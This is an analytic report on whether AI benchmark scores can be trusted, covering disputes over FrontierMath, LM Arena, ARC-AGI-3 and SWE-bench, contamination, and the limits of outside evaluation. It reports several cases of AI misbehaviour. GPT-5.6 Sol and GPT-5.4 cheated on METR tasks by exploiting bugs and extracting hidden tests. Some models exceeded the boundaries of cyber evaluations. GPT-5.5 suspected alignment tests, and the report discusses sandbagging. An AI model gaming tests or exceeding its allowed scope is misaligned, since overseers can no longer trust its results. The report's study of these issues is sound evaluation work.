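Epoch AI has documented several such problems in its own tests on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that 21 of 290 problems kept failing with connection errors when Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Epoch AI marked them wrong after at least ten retries. The model scored 10%. If it had solved those 21 problems at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored just under 11%, so the errors probably had little effect on its score. Grok 4 had errors on 8 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier.

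In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem because newer models increasingly ran over the old limit. Two months later, it found an error in its grading of one problem and credited GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 with correct answers.

A tester can guard against some of this by first reproducing a known score. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on an outside host to keep its test problems private, and it used public benchmarks to check that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service.

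### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then its strongest reasoning model, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to keep them out of the models' training data.

The following month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about it. The Decoder reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material.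 There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that the model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI said OpenAI's own score might have been higher because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per problem, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used.

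The change of problems probably can't explain the whole difference. A model that scored 25% on 180 problems solved 45 of them. If the larger set included those 45, the model would still have scored 15.5% even if it failed every other problem.

The model had changed as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes benchmarks of abstract reasoning, found the released o3 significantly weaker than the version OpenAI had previewed in December.

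Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He didn't know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores, but was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the models. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses o3-mini, which Epoch AI measured at 11%, against OpenAI's top figure of 32%.

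Expecting 25% from the model on sale was too optimistic, but the 10% result was little evidence that the higher score was made up or that such scores were far in the future. Epoch AI itself later measured 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025.

### Llama 4 on LM Arena

LM Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place.

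In its announcement, Meta attributed that rating to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which differed from the version anyone could download. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. When voters compared the downloadable version with its rivals, it ranked around 32nd.

Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). LeCun's later admission of fudging makes that denial hard to accept in full.

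Meta chose which model to enter in this test, and people wrongly assumed it was the one they could download. The rating looked independent because an outside body ran the test and the public voted, and there is no sign that anyone miscounted. An analyst who compared the exact version names would have noticed the difference on the day of the release.

Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick held up much better. The 2.8-point gap in Epoch AI's comparison is the largest of the seven, but chance could easily explain it. One misleading score is a reason to check a developer's other scores, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

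### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players.

The dispute over Astra began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

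OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes the model's history when it gets too long. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because its ChatGPT and Codex products use both settings.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games using two harnesses, which *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

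| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

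A table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance". Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the gain the table shows for Astra came partly from the software around the model. News outlets repeated the comparison, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage did so without mentioning the harness.

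When both models use the Standard harness, they score 62.7% and 7.8%, so a very large gain remains, about 55 points of the 92-point gap in OpenAI's table. The lead over Claude is harder to judge, because The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

ARC Prize considers both tests legitimate. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It plans to publish both results from now on. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using the Standard harness.

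OpenAI recommends its own settings for comparing models too, because those are the settings customers get. That seems right for someone deciding whether to buy Astra, but it is less convincing for rankings, because every developer could ask for the settings that suit its model. Still, the Standard harness isn't neutral, since it holds back models trained to build on their earlier reasoning.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* goes too far in the other direction when it describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. The adapter relies on documented features that any customer of OpenAI's API can use.

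OpenAI also changed several other numbers around the launch. Forlini found that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort, so OpenAI apparently switched to the best of the six effort levels, which added only 1.3 points. OpenAI does state in its post that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

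Archived copies of the post show larger swings. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8% in OpenAI's table. These percentages all fit a set of 41 problems, so the ten-point drop came from four problems. Astra's rate of hallucination (stating false things as fact) fell from 4.2% to 2%, then went back up. Some revisions helped competitors, such as those that raised two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark.

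OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, and noted that OpenAI could quickly rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improved. They also criticized the hallucination test's technical documentation, which doesn't even give the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a standard error, and they can't rerun the test because it is internal to OpenAI.

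Outsiders can still check the claim with a different test. On Artificial Analysis' own benchmark, hallucinations fell from 92% with Sol to 51% with Astra. These rates are far higher than OpenAI's 12.2% and 4.2%, presumably because the questions are much harder, but both tests showed a large improvement. The two models scored almost the same on Artificial Analysis' overall index, at 61.2 and 60.9. OpenAI had already published those scores in its launch table, although Live Science presented the small difference as contradicting OpenAI's results.

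### How often does anyone rerun a score?

The o3 and Astra scores got this much attention because the models were famous, but most scores are never tested a second time. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

Only one party reported 98.2% of the scores, but that party is often an outside leaderboard. Results that only the developer reported were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. The harness also matters most in agent tests, so the scores that most need a rerun are the most likely to lack an outside result.

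When several organizations reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them. For a hypothetical model that averages 75% on GPQA Diamond, two single runs would differ by more than five points only about 7% of the time.

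When a developer's score differs from an outsider's, the published record rarely allows anyone to find the cause. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results omitted at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers reported none.

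Developers of downloadable models don't often include outside tests in their own reports either. In the sample of 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu examined, eight contained any evaluation by a third party. Outsiders can download these models and test them later, so more of them may have had an independent check since. (No human has yet checked the language models' coding behind these counts.)

In these reports, 22 of the 40 teams copied at least some of the competing models' scores from other reports, and only eight tested the competing models under the same conditions as their own. When scores are copied, a two-point lead may come from a different prompt, harness or host.

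## Does a confirmed score show the ability that is claimed?

Outsiders can reproduce a score exactly and still be misled about the model's ability, because a rerun repeats any flaws in the test. If the answer key has errors, or the model saw the solutions in training, everyone who runs the test gets the same misleading score.

### Faulty tests

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses real software bugs that open-source projects have already fixed. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and writes its own fix. To count as correct, the fix must pass the project's tests, which the model can't see. But the project's programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so other correct fixes may fail.

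Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining problems were hard or broken, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 were seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered only one of the three bugs that its tests checked.

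The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI reviewed, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500, or about 16%. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above what models had already reached. An analyst who concluded from the slow progress that AI coding had stalled would have been misled by the test. OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 struggled with, so it would have missed most cases of the opposite fault, where lax tests let a wrong fix pass.

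OpenAI's next audit found faults of both kinds. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. In a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a programmer estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

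The engineers counted only 65.9% of the tasks as sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 percentage points, even if it solved every sound one. Lax tests probably explain most of those passes. In the other cases, the model's output must have happened to meet an unstated requirement or reproduced an answer from its training data.

In mathematics, a wrong answer key nearly always lowers scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original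 50 problems had errors. If those 19 were impossible to get right, a model that made no mistakes would have scored 62%.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The disputed figures for o3, OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%, both came from the uncorrected problems, so they were probably somewhat too low.

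Correcting a flawed benchmark can change how models rank. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after a benchmark was fixed. An error in the answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem, but some faults affect only certain models. On one benchmark, the correct answer was "$5" and the grading software rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00", which penalizes a model for how it formats a correct answer.

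The Stanford researchers found such faults by looking for questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong. A language model reviewed these questions and flagged the suspicious ones for people to check. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. This method, too, is better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

### Contamination

One way to detect contamination is to prompt a model for details it could hardly produce unless it had been trained on the test. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each problem and the official fix, and allowed it 15 turns to get those details from another model. A third model judged how much the tested model reproduced, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had been trained on some of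 the problems. Gemini, given only a problem's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Recall proves that a model has seen a problem, but not how many points this added to its score. The best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those are worth about 6 points, as much as the best score had risen in six months, although older models may have memorized some of the same answers. One of the 31 required a setting named "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web software Django had added this setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might have known that too, so it's hard to separate contamination from ordinary expertise.

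Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Bean and colleagues cite researchers who did this for GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark. Models did significantly worse on the new questions, probably because their training data included the old ones.

When OpenAI repeated its probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. But an agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can look it up during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

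Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, measured how much models' scores depend on looking up existing fixes, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had retrieved the fix from the change history or the web. After Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes with Anthropic, Claude's developer, but the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped by a similar amount.

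Opus could earn most of its score without retrieving fixes, so the 63% is not a reason to dismiss most of that score. If the percentage holds for the whole benchmark, retrieved fixes accounted for 55 of the 87 points. Without them, Opus would have scored 32% if it had been unable to solve those tasks by itself. It scored 73% with web access restricted, so it could earn about three quarters of the retrieved points without looking anything up. The restriction may also have blocked ordinary documentation, in which case even the 14-point drop overstates how much the model gained by copying.

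Private tests are the strongest evidence that memorization doesn't explain the recent gains. All but 12 of the FrontierMath problems are unpublished. In late 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of the benchmark. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The corrections help explain the rise, but wrong answer keys affected fewer than half of the problems, so they can't explain a 2%. OpenAI is the only developer with access to part of the benchmark, and it didn't make Fable 5. (A developer can still train its models on problems that resemble a private test, which may raise the score by more than it raises mathematical ability in general.)

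### Tests that measure something else

A test without errors or leaks may still not measure the ability it is named after. Bean and 29 expert reviewers looked for signs of this problem in 445 benchmark papers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

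In 12.3% of cases, the benchmark's makers used only questions that were easy to obtain, which can limit what a score shows. For example, questions from a math exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do arithmetic with harder numbers.

The review has its own weaknesses. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The papers come from academic conferences up to 2024, so the review leaves out many tests that companies have built for themselves. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math and object only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning, so their criticism is not of benchmarks in general.

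Developers add a further problem by choosing which tests to advertise and what to call them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most common, the math competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two new models from their announcements will therefore often find few tests in common.

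Developers also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An analyst should check what a benchmark contains before accepting a developer's label for it.

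Known errors in a benchmark didn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, though, and developers often publish more results in their technical documents.

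Comparing how benchmarks rank the same models can also show whether they measure different things. Two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that this often wasn't so. Tests with different labels ranked the models about as similarly as tests with the same label.

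The method can distinguish abilities that really differ. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones, as one would expect of an overcautious model.

Desai and colleagues also found individual tests that seem to measure something other than their stated subject. The BBQ benchmark, for example, is supposed to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from this. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A developer that reports a better BBQ accuracy score may therefore have built a model that reasons better but is no less biased.

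### When the model cheats

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules of the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

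METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

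METR had to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated, and the choice can change the success rate a lot. Suppose that in ten runs on 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (4/7) if the tester excludes the cheating runs.

To get a time horizon, the tester fits a curve in which the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. If the success rate is 80% at 4 hours and 40% at 16 hours, the logarithm falls from 1.39 to −0.41 over two doublings, or 0.90 per doubling. It reaches zero, which means even odds, after 1.39 / 0.90 = 1.55 doublings, so the horizon is 4 × 2^1.55, or about 12 hours. The table repeats this calculation for the other two rules, next to METR's real estimates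 for Sol.

| Cheating runs count as | Invented model: success at 16 hours | Invented model: time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 40% | 12 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No data | 57% | 23 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 70% | 141 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

In the invented example, three runs out of ten change the horizon by a factor of 12. This happens because a higher success rate on the longest tasks flattens the curve, and a flat curve crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any the tester used. METR considers 270 hours well outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

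An enthusiast could use the same runs to claim that the model works alone for nearly seven working weeks, and a skeptic could use them to claim that it is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer ranks it. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure seems right for a customer who wants to know whether the model will do the work as asked. But it probably underestimates what the model could do if it followed the rules, since Cursor's experiment suggests that models often copy answers they could have worked out. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

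METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so another tester using the same scoring rule might get a different horizon.

METR still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it.

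### Many imperfect tests that agree

METR's fallback was reasonable because tests with different faults are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. For example, a wrong answer key in a math benchmark is unrelated to a leaked fix in a coding benchmark.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test score rises with probability 0.9 if a new model is better, and with probability 0.5 if it isn't, because of faults such as leaked test questions or lucky runs. One rising score then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises a 20% belief that the model is better to 31%. If six scores rise and the tests' faults are independent, the ratio is 1.8^6, or about 34, and the belief rises to 89%. If all six tests share a single fault, so that either all the scores rise or none do, the ratio is still 1.8 and the belief should rise only to 31%.

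A combined index turns many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, doesn't simply average the scores, because developers report different tests and some tests are much harder than others. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a slope a, which reflects how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones:

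expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available scores at once. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it.

This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1, and an old model scores 50% on an easy test. A middle model scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and a new model scores 90% on the hard test. A score of 90% means capability exceeds difficulty by 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The middle model is therefore 2.2 units above the old one, and the new model is 2.2 units above the middle one, or 4.4 above the old one. An index can thus keep tracking progress after models master the older tests, as long as some models have taken both old and new tests.

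The formula also still works fairly well when faults affect all models equally. Wrong answer keys make a test look harder than it is, but they don't change which model ranks higher. They also make the best models look closer in ability than they are, because the formula treats 100% as the highest possible score when the broken problems may cap scores at 62%.

Faults that many tests share are a bigger danger. If developers train their models on large numbers of exam-style questions, scores could rise on most exam-style tests without an equal gain elsewhere. Results from Desai and colleagues suggest that this is a real possibility. Tests with the same scoring format ranked models alike, and sharing a format predicted this similarity better than being designed to measure the same ability (with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). The effect was strongest for tests that use a language model as the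 grader. Agreement among ten such tests is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

A more favorable explanation for the agreement between tests is that models have something like general ability, and better models are better at most things. Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't separate out such a factor. The openly available models in their sample also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and almost any test would rank the largest above the smallest. Two leading models with similar scores on an index could still have quite different strengths.

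An index also can't show whether a harness upgrade raised a model's scores on many agent tests together, or whether the model cheated on all of them. Its units don't measure how much more useful a model is at work, either. An analyst can learn more from a few tests chosen for their different weaknesses. Claude Fable 5's result on unpublished math problems can't come from leaked solutions, and Opus 4.8's 73% on SWE-bench Pro can't come from fixes it looked up during the test. If a new model improves on both tests, and on unpublished games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, a real gain is by far the simplest explanation.

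## What do outside evaluators add, and what if they cannot use the model?

In a third-party evaluation, an outside body runs its own test of a model, before or after release. Because the outsiders choose the tasks and the scoring, they can find mistakes that a rerun of the developer's test would repeat. But they usually need access to the model. Anyone can check a proof that an unreleased model wrote, but outsiders can confirm most other abilities only as far as the developer lets them test the model.

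An outside test can show that a developer understated its progress. In 2025 OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later gave both models the harder version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

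Outsiders also revise scores downward. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. (The same problem later left GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable estimate.)

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science of evaluation not yet mature enough for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. It still values them as an independent check on companies' claims.

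### What each kind of access can show

Outsiders may see anything from a staged demonstration to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | At most, that the system did the task once | How many attempts failed, and whether anyone helped |
| Testers whom the developer chose | Whether the model can do tasks the testers bring | Whether other testers would agree |
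| Public product or API | Reliability, cost and performance on fresh tasks | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Pre-release access with safeguards off | The model's underlying ability | Whether customers will get the same model |
| Internal records | How many runs the developer made, and what it left out | Anything the developer withheld or didn't record |
| Model weights | Abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out | What the company later builds around the model |

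A staged demonstration is much more convincing if an outsider supplies the task on the day, because the developer can't pick a task it already knows the model can do.

OpenAI invited experts to test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on biological scenarios of their own and judge how much the model would help a novice, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The experts knew what real laboratory work involves, which a benchmark may not capture. But OpenAI chose the experts, and they gave their opinions without measuring what novices could do.

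Once a model is on sale, thousands of people can test it on work that the developer never saw. This is usually the best check on claims about reliability and cost, but a poor check on what the model could do without its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide a model's true limits and that usage caps can prevent testers from collecting enough data.

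Before release, some evaluators therefore get a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request. They may also be able to turn off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. A tester who runs the same tasks with and without safeguards learns what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards stop. This access also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of recent cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners.

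Internal records can show how many runs a developer made before it published the best one, but outsiders rarely see much of them. For one of METR's evaluations, OpenAI told METR only that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI shared more when it tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, its downloadable model, for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had outside reviewers assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

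The model's private reasoning is also useful to evaluators, because its answers alone can look more reassuring than they should. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% of the comparison runs.

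Access to a model's internals helps most with rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times will see nothing with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, a single query is enough to calculate the chance of that exact answer. (For long answers this is harder, because the model could express the same content in many ways.)

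Evaluators with full access to a model's weights can also train it further on a task to see whether an ability surfaces. They can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, so they don't need to take the weights away. Anyone can train a downloadable model further, so claims about these models are the easiest to check.

### What does "we found nothing" mean?

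Short access periods limit what evaluators can do. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones.

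Shortening a test mainly makes its negative findings weaker evidence. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the ability exists, a one-week test would find it half the time and a longer test would find it 90% of the time. Assuming neither test ever reports an ability that isn't there, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 25% if the one-week test finds nothing, and to about 6% if the longer test finds nothing.

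Even a rushed test can prove that a model can do something, because a successful attack is valid evidence no matter how quickly testers find it.

The computing budget matters in the same way. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. A result like this is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators say so in their reports. This is good advice, although developers may favor it most when they have a low score to explain.

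### Who pays, who picks the tests and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline the payment. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the leading developers would pay into. Evaluators would depend less on the company they were testing, though they would still depend on the industry.

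A developer that pays for a test may also get to see the questions. OpenAI, for example, got access to most of FrontierMath's solutions because it funded the test. SecureBio keeps part of each of its tests within the organization and regularly compares scores on the private and shared tasks. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, those tasks may have leaked into its training data.

Developers can have good reasons to influence a test's setup. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding product, so that a bare harness doesn't make them look weaker than they are. But, as with ARC-AGI-3, this could distort comparisons with competitors' models.

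Many evaluators also need permission to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require assessors to submit their work for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after this review. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research based on the publicly available version, so an evaluator with that contract could repeat its tests after release and publish the results freely.

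A developer that can block reports can quietly hire several evaluators and publish only one favorable report. This weakens the evidence, just as picking the best of many test runs does. Suppose each evaluator has a 90% chance of approving a true claim and a 20% chance of approving a false one. If the developer hired one evaluator, a favorable report is 4.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If it hired three whose errors are independent, getting at least one favorable report is only about twice as likely.

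SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information in its reports but does not let them remove unfavorable findings. If it redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

The model that evaluators test may not be the one customers get, as happened with o3. Even an unchanged model can behave differently with new filters or instructions, and a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to make such changes before release.

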